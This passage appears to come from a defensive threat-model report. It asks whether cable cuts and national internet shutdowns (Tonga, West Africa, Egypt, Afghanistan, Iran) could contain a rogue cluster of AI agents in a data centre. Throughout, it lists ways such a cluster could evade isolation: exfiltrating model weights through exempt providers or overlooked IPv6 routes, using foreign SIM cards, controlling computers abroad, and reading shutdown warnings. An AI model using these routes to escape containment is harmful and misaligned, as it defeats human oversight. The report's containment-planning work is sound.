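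That result would be hard to repeat at a national gateway. The researchers gave each method the traffic of one run at a time, while a gateway carries the traffic of thousands of agents mixed with everyone else's. Even if a monitor could separate the runs, a false-alarm rate of about 1% would produce roughly 300 false alarms an hour in a data centre with 30,000 harmless runs an hour. An operator might investigate one alarm carefully, but it couldn't disconnect a customer for every alarm.

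### Delay

A link's capacity is how much data it can carry per second, and its delay is how long a message takes to arrive. Light in glass fibre covers about 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds, so a message to a computer 10,000 km away and the reply together take at least 100 milliseconds. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would produce five tokens in that time. The wait is trivial for an agent that makes a decision every 80 seconds.

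Real connections are slower than the physical minimum because cables don't run straight and routers add delay. *Internet Speed in Tonga*, from the speed-test site SpeedGEO, reports average round trips to a test server of 60 ms to 107 ms, depending on the provider, between April 2025 and March 2026. Reaching a more distant server would take longer. Tongan broadband connections averaged 9.7 Mbit/s for uploads in the same test, so only about five of them could send the agents' 48 Mbit/s of text.

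Delay adds up when one step has to wait for another. The typical web page in *Page weight & requests* involves 71 separate requests. At 107 ms each, they would take 7.6 seconds one after another, although browsers avoid most of this by making many requests at once. Delay can also make voice and video conversations awkward. Telephone engineers usually try to keep it below about 150 ms in each direction. A good cable allows this over most distances, but the AI system's processing time adds to the delay.

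Distance can also slow large copies, because the sender can transmit only a limited amount of data before it must wait for the receiver to confirm that some has arrived. With an old limit of 64 KB and a round trip of 100 ms, a single connection carries about 5 Mbit/s however fast the cable is, and the one-terabyte copy would take nearly 18 days. Modern software allows far more data in transit, so distance is not a reliable way to slow a copy down.

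A few activities are impossible from far away. Some trading firms put their computers beside a stock exchange to save fractions of a millisecond, and a cluster across an ocean couldn't compete with them. Controlling a fast-moving machine would also be difficult unless it could react to its surroundings by itself. Sending emails, writing code and logging in to other computers still work with delays of a second or more.

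### What a link of 100 Mbit/s would allow

A 100 Mbit/s link is thin for a data centre, but the text from all 30,000 agents would use less than half of it. The agents could send emails, post on websites, write software and give commands to computers abroad, and the link would barely restrict them.

Web research would be much slower. Using the whole link, the cluster could download five average pages a second, or one page per agent every 100 minutes. If only 300 agents used the web, each could open a page a minute, which is a normal pace. Copying the trillion-parameter model would take about 22 hours, also using the whole link.

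The link could carry 50 video calls at once, enough for fraud against selected people but not for 30,000 conversations. Training a model jointly with other sites by ordinary methods would be impractical at this capacity.

These limits apply only to data that has to cross the link. If the agents gained access to computers abroad, those computers could download web pages over their own connections and send back only the few lines the agents needed. The cluster could then do a lot of web research over a link that carried little besides text. A thin link therefore gives the most protection before the agents have access to any computers outside the country.

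## Accidental cable cuts: Tonga in 2022 and West Africa in 2024

Tonga had one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022. The country had almost no internet for nearly five days and no fibre connection abroad for 38 days. In March 2024, four of Côte d'Ivoire's five cables failed off the coast on the same morning. Traffic there fell to 14% of normal but had almost recovered a day later, weeks before a ship repaired any of the cables.

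### How the eruption cut Tonga off

*Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage* (Tomé, 2022) reports that about 70% of Tonga's 105,000 people live on the main island, Tongatapu. In 2022 the international cable ran 827 km from there to Fiji, where it connected to a larger trans-Pacific cable. A domestic cable linked Tongatapu to the Ha'apai and Vava'u island groups further north, whose cable traffic had to pass through Tongatapu to leave the country.

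The Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano exploded at 04:06 UTC (17:06 local time) on 15 January. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, reconstructs the cable failures in APNIC's *When volcanoes go bang, submarine cables do … what?* (2022). The domestic cable, which lay much closer to the volcano, failed at 04:30 UTC. The international cable kept working long enough for people in the capital to post videos of the tsunami. By 05:30 UTC the two main internet providers had almost no traffic, according to Cloudflare's *Tonga's likely lengthy Internet outage* (2022).

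Engineers can locate a break from land by sending light down the fibre and timing the reflection. In Tonga, this showed a break 37 km offshore. The landing station was intact. The cable passed about 50 km south of the volcano, and a tsunami alone doesn't normally damage a cable on the seabed. Speidel suspected turbidity currents, underwater avalanches of water and sediment. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake near an underwater mountain beside the break may have set one off, though he had no proof. The repair crew later found that a piece of the cable had moved 5 km towards the volcano, so something very powerful had crossed the seabed.

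### Who got the satellite capacity

Tonga had no working satellite backup for its internet. At first, people could reach the outside world only through a few satellite phones and the diplomatic missions' own equipment, and the ash cloud interfered with those. Tonga Communications Corporation (TCC), one of the two main operators, began to reconnect by satellite on 19 January. The monitoring firm Kentik saw the first signs at 22:37 UTC, according to The Record's *Tonga begins to come back online after volcanic eruption* (2022). The other operator, Digicel, had restored an intermittent satellite connection for all its customers by 27 January, according to Singh's *Digicel Restores Intermittent Internet Connection* (2022).

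By 4 February, 20 days after the eruption, TCC had more than 250 Mbit/s by satellite. Its chief executive, Sione Veikoso, said that Tonga needed more than 2,000 Mbit/s (Fonua, 2022, *Tonga starving for data as satellite capacity meets only 12.5% of demand*). Digicel also had satellite capacity, so the country as a whole had somewhat more than an eighth of what it needed. Veikoso explained that a big increase normally requires more than three months' notice, because the satellite company has to take the capacity from elsewhere.

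Each operator rationed its own capacity. TCC reconnected its fixed-line customers gradually, checking how much bandwidth they used before adding more. It limited mobile data to between 5 pm and 5 am. In Ha'apai it offered its connection to businesses and aid workers. Digicel offered capacity to the government, which could share it among ministries.

Relief agencies sent emergency workers separate satellite equipment to keep them off these overloaded networks. But Tonga's Covid rules required each shipment to spend three days in a government warehouse, according to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC Situation Report #3* (2022). Some of the equipment was still there more than two weeks after the eruption.

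Such rationing would have seriously hindered a remote cluster. The text that 30,000 agents write, at 48 Mbit/s, would have fitted within TCC's 250 Mbit/s, but it would have taken almost a fifth of that capacity while the company was watching usage closely and its mobile customers had no data in the daytime. In normal times, the same text would have been about 2% of what Tonga needed, and much easier to overlook. An operator with doubts about the data centre could also have left it disconnected, without anyone having to order a cut.

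### Waiting for a ship and spare cable

The repair ship Reliance left Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, about 4,700 km away, on 20 January, according to Reuters' *How engineers will repair the undersea communications cable*. It stopped in Samoa to load spare cable, much of it borrowed from other cable systems in the region, and reached Tonga on 2 or 3 February. Nearly half of the 38 days had passed before work at sea began. Tonga was still fairly lucky, because repairs worldwide take an average of a month and a half to begin.

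A ship lifts a broken cable from deep water by dragging a hook across the cable's route. In a simple case, the crew drags twice, once for each end. Near Tongatapu, the Reliance's crew dragged once to recover the end leading to the island and then six more times to bring up other pieces. They fixed another fault about 50 km further west. They also dragged three times for a missing repeater, a device that boosts the light signal, before giving up and installing a new one.

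The replacement section was about 90 km long, but the ship had arrived with only about 80 km of spare cable. The crew made up the difference with cable from the seabed, and the finished section consisted of more than half a dozen pieces. Traffic returned just after midnight UTC on 22 February. The round-trip delay Kentik measured fell from 670 to 139 milliseconds, according to The Record's *Tonga submarine cable repaired, restoring internet after eruption* (2022).

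The northern islands had to wait much longer. Their domestic cable was missing about 80 km. The Reliance and its crew were already there and had just repaired the other cable, but they had only about 30 km of cable left on board, so they couldn't reconnect Vava'u. The ship went back to Papua New Guinea, and Speidel expected new cable to take six to nine months.

### The 2019 break and Tonga's second cable

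Tonga had a shorter outage three years earlier. The international cable failed on 20 January 2019 and service returned on 2 February, according to RNZ (2019). The domestic cable failed too. The two cables lay close together near Tongatapu, and a satellite engineer told Matangi Tonga that a trawler dragging an anchor might have cut both.

Within five days, the New Zealand company Spark had restored 100 Mbit/s by satellite, about a quarter of what the country usually used, according to SubTel Forum. Officials blocked Facebook and YouTube to leave room for essential services. People queued at the operators' offices to get online, and The Express Tribune (2019) reported that banking, flight bookings and business orders had priority.

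These figures imply that Tonga normally used about 400 Mbit/s in 2019, compared with the more than 2,000 Mbit/s it needed in 2022. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, but demand had clearly grown much faster than the emergency supply. Blocking websites such as Facebook would also have done little to restrict a cluster, because its agents could still have sent email or logged in to distant computers.

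Tonga now has a second international cable, a 405 km branch from the trans-Pacific Hawaiki cable to the existing landing station on Vava'u, according to AIFFP's *Expanding digital connectivity in Tonga via a second international undersea cable*. AIFFP, the Australian government's infrastructure fund for the Pacific, paid for most of the branch. The Prince Regent commissioned it on 26 May 2026 and named it Tu'i Vava'u, according to Matangi Tonga's *Tu'i Vava'u international undersea cable commissioned by Prince Regent* (2026). But Developing Telecoms reported that Hawaiki's owner, BW Digital, was still preparing the new cable for commercial service over the following months, so it may not have carried customers' traffic straight away.

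The new cable helps Vava'u more than it helps Tongatapu, where most people live. If the Fiji cable breaks, traffic from Tongatapu has to go north over the domestic cable to reach the new one, and the domestic cable failed in 2019, 2022 and 2024. A repeat of the 2022 eruption could therefore leave Vava'u online and Tongatapu dependent on satellites. TCC and Digicel have arranged satellite backup since 2022, which should at least shorten the initial period without any connection.

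A second cable also doesn't necessarily add a second organisation that would have to agree to a cut. AIFFP's *Tonga's second international cable officially launched* describes training for staff at Tonga Cable Limited, the company behind the Fiji cable, to maintain the new system. If that company runs the Tongan end of both cables, it could probably switch off both.

### Four cables in one canyon

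The cables ACE (Africa Coast to Europe), MainOne, SAT-3 and WACS (the West Africa Cable System) failed off Côte d'Ivoire on 14 March 2024. They broke about 107 km from Abidjan, in the Trou Sans Fond Canyon, where the water is more than 3 km deep. MainOne's operator said this ruled out anchors and fishing as causes, according to Africa Bandwidth Maps' *Four West African Submarine Cables Damaged* (2024).

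The probable cause is an underwater landslide that started a turbidity current. Ingale, Parnell-Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of the landslide in recordings from underwater microphones near Ascension Island, about 1,800 km away, and reported the results in *Hydroacoustic Signals Recorded by CTBTO Network Suggest a Possible Submarine Landslide*. The microphones belong to the international network that detects nuclear tests. Of seven candidate sounds from the days around the break, one came from the direction of the canyon. It lasted up to 85 seconds and began about 44 hours before the cables failed. Seismometers on land did not record it, which suggests it started at sea.

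The direction of the sound is decent evidence, but it does not identify the canyon, because at that distance the uncertainty in the bearing covers a band nearly 300 km wide. The timing is also a problem. A current that took 44 hours to reach the cables would have averaged 0.72 metres per second, while earlier landslide currents that broke cables moved at between 1.8 and 20 metres per second. Ingale and colleagues suggest that the current sped up on the way down, and say that only a seabed survey could confirm the cause. Still, no other explanation seems likely for several cables failing together at that depth.

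Sahoo and Acharya's rule flags all four cables because they come ashore at Abidjan, but they broke more than 100 km from the coast. The shared risk came from their route across the canyon, and the common landing zone was only indirect evidence of that route.

A fifth cable at Abidjan, Maroc Telecom West Africa (MTWA), kept working. The Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* infers that it followed a different path. It may also have survived by luck. *Novel sensor array helps to understand submarine cable faults off West Africa* finds that during earlier turbidity currents off Taiwan and the Congo, some cables survived while others on either side of them broke, perhaps because the currents eroded only parts of the seabed.

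### Why Ghana lost more than Togo

The Internet Society lists 13 affected countries: Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Namibia, Niger, Nigeria, South Africa and Togo. The table combines the Internet Society's list of cables with Africa Bandwidth Maps' report of the lowest traffic that IODA, an outage-monitoring project, measured on 14 March.

| Country | Damaged cables | Other cables | Lowest traffic, as a share of normal |
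|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | ACE, MainOne, SAT-3, WACS | MTWA | 14% |
| Ghana | ACE, MainOne, SAT-3, WACS | Glo-1 | 16% |
| Guinea | ACE | None | 23% |
| Benin | ACE, SAT-3 | MTWA | 29% |
| Cameroon | SAT-3, WACS | SAIL, NCSCS | 37% |
| Liberia | ACE | None | 38% |
| Namibia | WACS | Equiano | 56% |
| Nigeria | ACE, MainOne, SAT-3, WACS | Equiano, Glo-1, NCSCS | 69% |
| Togo | WACS | Equiano, MTWA | Normal |

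The number of cables a country had predicts very little about how much traffic it kept. Ghana had five cables and kept only 16% of its traffic, while neighbouring Togo had three and saw no clear drop. Whether a country had Google's Equiano cable, which does not land in Côte d'Ivoire, is a much better predictor. Every country in the table with Equiano kept more than half of its traffic, and no country without it kept more than 38%. Operators elsewhere in the region also used fibre across land borders to reach Equiano, and traffic on the cable rose fourfold.

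Ghana's surviving cable, Glo-1, was too small to help much. In 2022 it carried 30 of the country's 1,510 Gbit/s of international capacity, and the four cables that later failed carried the other 98%. Ghana's regulator said the country had lost all its capacity on SAT-3 and 90% on each of the other three. Applied to the 2022 figures, those losses would leave about 165 Gbit/s, or 11% of the total, close to the 16% that IODA measured. Ghana's connectivity was still below normal two weeks later.

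Côte d'Ivoire recovered much faster. Its traffic rose from 27% of normal at 3 am on 15 March to 94% by 4:30 am. A jump that sudden suggests operators had spent the day arranging capacity on working cables and then moved a lot of traffic at once. Few people are online at that hour, so the new route may have been more congested in the evening.

A country with one damaged cable could also recover before it was repaired. Liberia's only cable was ACE, but its traffic returned to its usual level within about a day, according to Team Cymru's *Insights into Internet Outages along Africa's Western Coast*. Liberia lies on the European side of the break, so the part of ACE leading to Europe was probably still usable. The Gambia, also on ACE and further north, may have had an even shorter interruption. Tomé and Belson (2024), in *Undersea cable failures cause Internet disruptions for multiple African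 countries*, saw a disruption there at around 05:00 UTC, while Africa Bandwidth Maps counts its traffic as normal.

Landlocked countries could lose most of their traffic even with links to many neighbours. Burkina Faso has fibre links to six countries, but several of those had lost the same cables, and its traffic fell to 21% of normal. Niger kept 77% of its normal traffic by using satellites and fibre through Burkina Faso to Benin.

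Operators with links on Africa's east coast could send some traffic that way, but several cables on that side had already broken in the Red Sea on 24 February. Spare capacity on another coast is therefore less dependable than it looks on a cable map.

Ghana's operators told the regulator to expect repairs to take at least five weeks from the dispatch of the ships. SAT-3 was fully restored sooner, by 6 April, 23 days after the break. In April 2024 the operators of the other cables expected to restore ACE by 14 April, WACS between 25 April and 5 May, and MainOne between 5 and 16 May, up to nine weeks after the break.

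### What this means for a remote cluster

West Africa's repairs took about as long as Tonga's, and in some cases probably longer. Tonga suffered more because it had no other cable to use in the meantime. Its operators had to piece together satellite capacity from companies that normally want months of notice, while operators in Côte d'Ivoire could buy capacity on working cables in about a day. Each region lost several cables to a single hazard, so a backup was useful only if it lay somewhere else and had room for the extra traffic.

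A cluster in Côte d'Ivoire could have kept working through almost all of the disruption. The country used about 963 Gbit/s of international capacity at the end of 2023. If traffic was roughly proportional to capacity, the 14% left at the worst point was about 135 Gbit/s. Text from 30,000 agents would have taken less than 0.04% of that, and even 10 Gbit/s of web browsing would have taken about 7%. Congestion would have affected the browsing, because everyone else was competing for the same capacity. The text would probably have got through with some delay.

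However, these are national figures, and a data centre depends on its own provider. MainOne supplied 39% of the capacity Côte d'Ivoire was using. A data centre that relied only on MainOne's cable would have been offline until it or its provider found another route, even while other Ivorian networks still worked. People trying to isolate one building would therefore need to know which cables its provider uses and whether the provider has a contract for backup capacity.

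## Short nationwide shutdowns: Egypt in 2011 and Afghanistan in 2025

One night in January 2011, 94% of Egypt's address blocks disappeared from the global routing tables, and most remained missing for five and a half days. Afghanistan lost about 99% of its announced addresses one evening in September 2025, and service returned after two days. Both governments disconnected most of their country within half an hour, and neither needed a repair ship to reconnect it. But neither shutdown lasted a week, and in Afghanistan much of the harm was to the state itself.

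### How Egypt's routes disappeared

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began around 25 January 2011, and users reported the same day that they couldn't reach Twitter. An official denied that the government was blocking any social media. The government then ordered internet providers to shut down, according to Dainotti and colleagues. Public BGP records date the route withdrawals to the second but don't show when the order was given, so the delay between the order and its effect is unknown.

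At 20:00 UTC on 27 January (22:00 in Cairo), routers abroad had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. Fifteen of them, all from one provider, disappeared at 20:24, and over the next two hours the losses grew to 236. The main collapse began at 22:12 and removed about 2,500 blocks in 20 minutes. By 23:30 only 176 were left. The early losses may have come from providers that obeyed the shutdown order first, or from ordinary faults.

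Fifty-one ASes managed Egypt's addresses, but Dainotti and colleagues single out six main ones, including the state provider. Each lost its routes in its own series of steps. Routers sometimes delay their updates and their clocks differ, so the researchers draw no conclusions from the sequence about who decided what, and when. They do think the key decisions were closely synchronised.

Libya's government had less to coordinate when it cut off the internet three weeks later, because one state-owned AS held nearly all the country's addresses. On the night of 18 February, 12 of Libya's 13 address blocks disappeared within a few minutes. Earlier that evening, traffic had dropped for about an hour and a half while every route stayed in place, which Dainotti and colleagues interpret as a test of packet filtering. The next night Libya withdrew its routes for an hour, then announced them again while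 continuing to block the traffic. In March it used only filtering, for nearly four days.

### What stayed connected in Egypt

One Egyptian provider kept all 83 of its address blocks online for almost four days. Dainotti and colleagues, who hide most network names to protect the people involved, call it EgAS7. Its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks, and observers speculated that the government had spared it for that reason. If so, the government was using an allowlist, a list of users who keep their connection while everyone else loses it. Alternatively, the provider may have resisted the order for a while. Its routes all disappeared almost at once at 20:46 UTC on 31 January.

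A data centre that bought its connection from EgAS7 would have had about 94 hours of normal service during a national shutdown. At 1 Gbit/s, that is long enough to copy the one-terabyte model abroad more than 40 times. A large AI data centre might well earn its provider an exemption, because it brings in foreign money and other businesses depend on it.

The shutdown also missed some less visible paths. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, had few users in 2011, and Egypt's IPv6 routes stayed up throughout. Dainotti and colleagues think the operators more likely overlooked them than defied the order. Some of the state provider's address blocks also remained reachable through foreign networks. On 1 February the researchers sent test packets from Italy to addresses in these blocks, and computers in at least three of the blocks replied. Most Egyptians could not have used these paths,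 but software searching for a connection abroad would need only one.

### Workarounds, cost and reconnection

Many landlines still worked, so some Egyptians connected old modems to them and dialled internet providers abroad. French Data Network, a non-profit provider, offered free access this way. Google and Twitter also set up phone numbers where callers could leave voice messages, which they posted online.

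Dial-up would be somewhat useful to AI agents. At about 34 kbit/s, one call could carry the text of roughly 20 agents writing at the rate assumed earlier, but copying the one-terabyte model over the same line would take about seven and a half years.

The OECD put the direct cost of the shutdown at a minimum of about $90 million, or $18 million a day. This covers lost telecoms and internet revenue but not losses in tourism, call centres or online trade, so the full cost was higher. The protests grew despite the shutdown, and Dainotti and colleagues suggest it may even have brought more people onto the streets.

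The first routes returned at 09:29 UTC on 2 February, and more than 2,500 address blocks were back 27 minutes later. By then the banks' provider had been offline for about 37 hours. That outage must have made the shutdown more expensive, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was why the government restored access. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

### Afghanistan's provincial cuts

The Taliban began by cutting fibre-optic internet in one northern province, Balkh. On 15 September 2025 a spokesman for its governor announced that the Taliban's leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, had suspended the service to "prevent vice", according to *Out of reach* (2025), a briefing paper from the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA). Akhundzada rules from Kandahar in the south, while many of his ministers work in Kabul. Belson's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (2025)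 reports shutdowns in as many as 15 provinces that month. Mobile data mostly kept working, but IODA's *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025) describes it as slower and more expensive.

The authorities soon made exceptions. In some provinces they reconnected government offices, consulates, banks, commercial centres and UN offices. Belson cites a report that in Kandahar only direct links for important offices came back, including those of the customs service and the national identity card directorate. Herat had an internet curfew instead, with traffic at about half its usual level between 21:00 and 08:00.

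Officials also talked of building a more permanent system. The Balkh spokesman promised an alternative for essential needs, according to Egypt Independent (2025). *Taliban Leader's Internet Shutdown Order Deemed Final* (2025), from the London-based broadcaster Afghanistan International, quotes sources in Kandahar who said Akhundzada had ordered a new company to supply government offices and diplomatic missions. If anyone had started to build this system, it wasn't ready when the whole country went offline two weeks later.

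Afghanistan International reports, from unnamed sources, that Taliban leaders in Kandahar had decided about a month before the national shutdown to cut fibre first and then restrict mobile internet. Before the shutdown, several ministers travelled to Kandahar to warn Akhundzada about the economic damage, but he rejected their appeals.

### The nationwide cut

At about 16:00 local time on Monday 29 September, customers of fixed-line providers lost service for almost half an hour, while mobile networks kept working. This may have been a test, as in Libya, or a false start. The nationwide shutdown began at about 17:00. It was the country's first, according to *Afghanistan Downs Internet to "Prevent Immorality"* (Madory, 2025). The Taliban banned the internet in 2001, but Afghanistan had no providers to disconnect then.

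Belson counts Afghanistan's announced addresses in blocks of 256. The total fell from 604 blocks to 197 in the first 20 minutes and kept falling for another 90 minutes. At the end of the day eight blocks were still visible, most from the mobile company Afghan Wireless and apparently routed through Pakistan Telecom. About three-quarters of the announced IPv6 space disappeared almost immediately, so the operators had not repeated Egypt's oversight. Traffic from Kabul lasted about half an hour longer than from the other provinces, perhaps because Afghan Wireless shut down more gradually.

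Roshan, Etisalat, Afghan Wireless and Afghan Telecom had warned their customers that the government had ordered them to suspend service temporarily. A Taliban official said the instruction came from the telecoms regulator and the ministry, according to Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025). The order therefore reached the companies before 17:00, but how long before is not public. In an emergency involving AI, such warnings could be harmful, because a message to all customers would also reach the data centre, and any agents that could read its email would know how long they had before the shutdown.

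Early local reports of the plan mentioned only fibre-optic internet, but phones stopped working too. *Internet cut triggers nationwide telecoms blackout* (Karokhel, 2025) describes mobile signals weakening over Monday night until connectivity fell below 1% of its normal level. The mobile towers probably depended on the same fibre to reach the rest of the network, so the loss of phone service would have been a side effect of cutting it. According to Dawn, however, the BBC later reported that Akhundzada had ordered both services cut.

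### What the blackout did to the government

The shutdown also disrupted government offices. Police had to use high-frequency radio and send messengers on motorcycles, and offices couldn't process passports or identity documents because the data sat in a central system. UNAMA learned this from interviews with 111 people in 32 of the 34 provinces. One journalist told UNAMA that government departments knew only that the cut had happened. Another said some members of the authorities had tried to flee. Rumours spread that there had been a coup, or that US forces had landed at Bagram airbase. These are individual recollections, but officials who had lost contact with their superiors could plausibly have thought the government had fallen.

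Cash machines also failed across the country, almost all banks closed, and nobody could make transfers at home or abroad. The shutdown came at the end of the month, so some people received their salaries late. At the Zaranj crossing from Iran, hundreds of lorries waited because customs officers needed the internet to record imports. This probably hurt the government directly, since it depends heavily on taxes on trade, according to the sanctions monitors' report in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 December 2025 from the Chair* (2025). Airlines cancelled flights, and the monitors say the shutdown disrupted air traffic control.

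Aid agencies were dealing with an earthquake and a wave of deportations from Pakistan. They couldn't register returnees electronically, and they ran out of cash to give them. Border camps became overcrowded as people waited for their money. When rain flooded tents in the earthquake zone, field staff couldn't call headquarters, so the families in those tents had nowhere to sleep for two days.

Health workers described nine child deaths that they connected to the blackout. Five were malnourished children in Badghis, in an understaffed hospital that could not call its doctors in. Interviews can't establish how many of the nine would have lived if the phones had worked. Nobody had planned for hospitals to lose phones, banking and emergency supplies at once, and anyone who proposes a national blackout as a safety measure should count such deaths among its harms.

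People found a few ways around the cut. Some business owners travelled to the Iranian border and bought Iranian SIM cards, which connected them to a network the Taliban did not control. A dairy trader visited her contracted shopkeepers by taxi to keep her milk from spoiling. The SIM cards are more relevant to a remote cluster, because a data centre near a border could also use a neighbouring country's mobile network if someone installed the equipment.

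### Who ended it, and why

Service returned at about 17:00 on 1 October, 48 hours after it stopped. The start, the extent and the approximate end of the blackout are well established. The Internet Society's tracker lists the episode as lasting nine days and 12 hours, presumably because the figure includes some of the provincial cuts or the restrictions that followed. The UN monitors report that mobile service afterwards dropped from 4G to 2G and that the authorities restricted several social media apps.

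The reasons are much less certain. Madory takes "immorality" to mean online classes for women and girls, whom the Taliban bar from secondary schools and universities. That fits the Taliban's other policies, but officials never gave it as the reason for the national cut. When the Associated Press reported that infrastructure repairs were to blame, the government's spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, denied it. In an interview published on 6 October, he told Sky News that the telecoms ministry had given him no official information. Asia-Plus' *Split within the Taliban* (2026) says officials blamed "technical problems", which conflicts with UNAMA's finding that they gave no official reason. A technical fault is implausible, because companies don't warn customers about faults on a regulator's orders.

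Most accounts of the reconnection credit officials in Kabul. The UN Secretary-General's *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (2025) says the prime minister, Mohammad Hassan Akhund, reportedly decided to restore the connection. According to the BBC investigation, insiders believed the Kabul ministers had acted against Akhundzada's order. *Afghanistan's digital dark age*, a New York Times report republished in Deccan Herald, suggests that officials, with or without his approval, had judged the shutdown unsustainable, but the newspaper could not confirm this.

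These accounts are consistent, but they may all rest on the same few insiders, and the UN monitors considered the reasons for the shutdown unclear. The timing also hints at a planned end, because service returned almost exactly 48 hours after the cut. But early reports said the cut would last "until further notice", and people in the industry had heard rumours of 30 days. On balance, a reversal by worried officials is more likely than a planned end.

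### Speed, obedience and staying power

| | Egypt, 2011 | Afghanistan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier restrictions | Twitter blocked two days before, according to users | Provincial fibre cuts from two weeks before |
| Addresses lost in the main 20 minutes | About 85% of blocks | 67% |
| Addresses lost by the end of the evening | 94% of blocks | About 99% |
| Operators that had to comply | Six main networks, plus smaller ones | At least four companies |
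| Known exceptions | The banks' provider for almost four days, IPv6, a few state-run blocks | A few blocks routed through Pakistan and a US company |
| Duration | 5.5 days | 2 days |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the Egyptian figures count each announced block of addresses once, whatever its size, while the Afghan figures measure the amount of address space. Neither measures how many people or computers lost service.

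These two cases support the claim that a government can always carry out the technical step of cutting its country off, provided it can give orders to every important operator. Egypt had to deal with more networks than Libya did, but this added minutes rather than days. The number of operators seems to affect how complete a shutdown is more than how quickly it happens, since each extra network is another chance for an exemption or a mistake.

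However, a government can take much longer to decide on a shutdown than to carry it out. In Afghanistan, if the unnamed sources are right, the decision came about six weeks before the national cut, and ministers spent part of that time arguing against it. Egypt's government acted within days of the first protests, when it believed its survival was at stake. A rogue cluster might alarm ministers much less. The evidence could be technical, disputed and supplied by a foreign company, while the harm from a blackout would be obvious.

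Keeping Afghanistan offline was harder than disconnecting it, even for the Taliban, who are unusually free of ordinary political pressure. According to the UN monitors, they do not seek popular consent and do not readily respond to international opinion. Akhundzada's ban on growing opium poppies has held for three years, although it ruined many farmers, but his blackout lasted two days. This is probably because the poppy ban mainly hurts people outside the government, while the blackout also cut off officials' own phones, banks and customs posts.

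Two cases can't establish how long every government would keep a shutdown going. Egypt's government kept its shutdown going nearly three times as long as Afghanistan's, perhaps because it left the banks' internet provider connected at first. Iran kept its shutdowns going for far longer in 2026 by leaving selected users connected. Exemptions make a long shutdown easier to maintain because they reduce the harm to the state. They also give a rogue cluster a possible way around the shutdown, since it would need access to just one exempt computer.

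Even two days could be enough to deal with a rogue cluster if the authorities used the time to reach the building and switch off its power. But in Afghanistan they would have had to organise this by radio and motorcycle. Authorities would do better to send people to the building first and cut the national connection only when they arrive, or to leave the phones on and cut just the data centre's own lines.

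## Iran's two shutdowns of 2026

Iran's government cut off most of the country's 90 million people from the global internet for more than two weeks in January 2026, and again for 87 days from 28 February. Networks abroad kept their routes to Iran throughout both shutdowns, but the state's gateway company discarded nearly all the traffic at the border. It let some approved users through, and let more through as the second shutdown went on.

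### One gateway and a domestic network

Most Iranian internet providers reach the rest of the world through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). A second gateway, at the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM), mainly serves universities. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes IPM's connection as technically separate from TIC's but subject to the same censorship. TIC can disconnect the customers of many providers by changing its own equipment, whereas Egypt's government had to deal with six main networks.

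Iran also has a National Information Network, which connects users and services inside the country and can keep working when international access stops. Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson mapped it in 2012 and found that it used addresses beginning with 10, which standards bodies reserve for private networks (Madory, 2026, *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*). Routers on the public internet don't carry traffic to these addresses, so nobody abroad can connect to a device that has no other address.

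The domestic network makes a shutdown less disruptive for the government, because its own offices and other important services can stay online. Afghanistan's blackout, by contrast, also disrupted connections inside the country, and its banks and customs posts stopped working. But Iran's network is a poor substitute for the internet. Users complained of bad service and heavy censorship, according to the Associated Press's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026).

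### From withdrawn routes to discarded traffic

In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iranian operators withdrew many of their BGP routes. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the share of Iran's allocated address blocks visible in BGP fell from 85.1% before the shutdown to 62.3% on 20 November and 54.7% a day later, a loss of about 440 blocks. The share is normally below 100% because Iran keeps some blocks in reserve or for domestic use. Each provider made the cut separately, and the whole process took more than 24 hours, according to Lantern, which develops software for evading censorship.

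IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) describes these withdrawals as the main method in 2019. But they can't explain the whole blackout, because more than half of the blocks were still visible at the lowest point, and the share of visible blocks was still normal on 17 November, the day after the blackout began. Operators must have been blocking traffic in other ways.

By 2026 TIC, the gateway company, relied almost entirely on discarding traffic. Routers abroad still had routes to Iran and passed packets on to TIC, which discarded them. TIC also stopped outgoing traffic. During Egypt's shutdown, infected computers there had kept sending stray packets abroad, but in Iran such traffic fell suddenly on 8 January.

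Madory argues that TIC kept its routes so that it could exempt some users from the shutdown. If it had withdrawn them all, networks abroad would have had no path to those users. BGP is also poorly suited to making exceptions, because most networks ignore announcements of blocks smaller than 256 addresses, whereas a rule on TIC's own router can exempt a single address.

The table combines Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's figures with those of IODA and Aceto and colleagues.

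| Shutdown | Length | Announced address blocks | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Fell from 85% to 55% of the total | Mobile and fixed-line users |
| Autumn 2022 | About 100 hours, spread over two weeks of nights | Small nightly dips | Mobile users only |
| June 2025 | 4 days to 2 weeks, depending on the count | Little change | Mobile and fixed-line users, with exceptions |
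| January 2026 | 10 to 19 days, depending on the count | Little change | Nearly everyone |
| February to May 2026 | 87 days | Little change | Everyone without special access |

In the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns, between 80% and 88% of the blocks stayed visible. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka call the method null routing, but they can't distinguish a null route from a firewall that drops packets from their test packets alone, and a person who lost service wouldn't have noticed the difference. Exempting one SIM card or website probably also required filters that check more than a packet's destination.

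### How the January shutdown unfolded

Protests over the economy spread in late December 2025. From 29 December, people in Tehran and several other cities reported local internet cuts and very slow connections, which barely showed in national traffic figures. Field reports collected by Filterwatch, an Iran-focused digital rights project, suggest that the authorities made these changes at individual mobile towers and provider sites.

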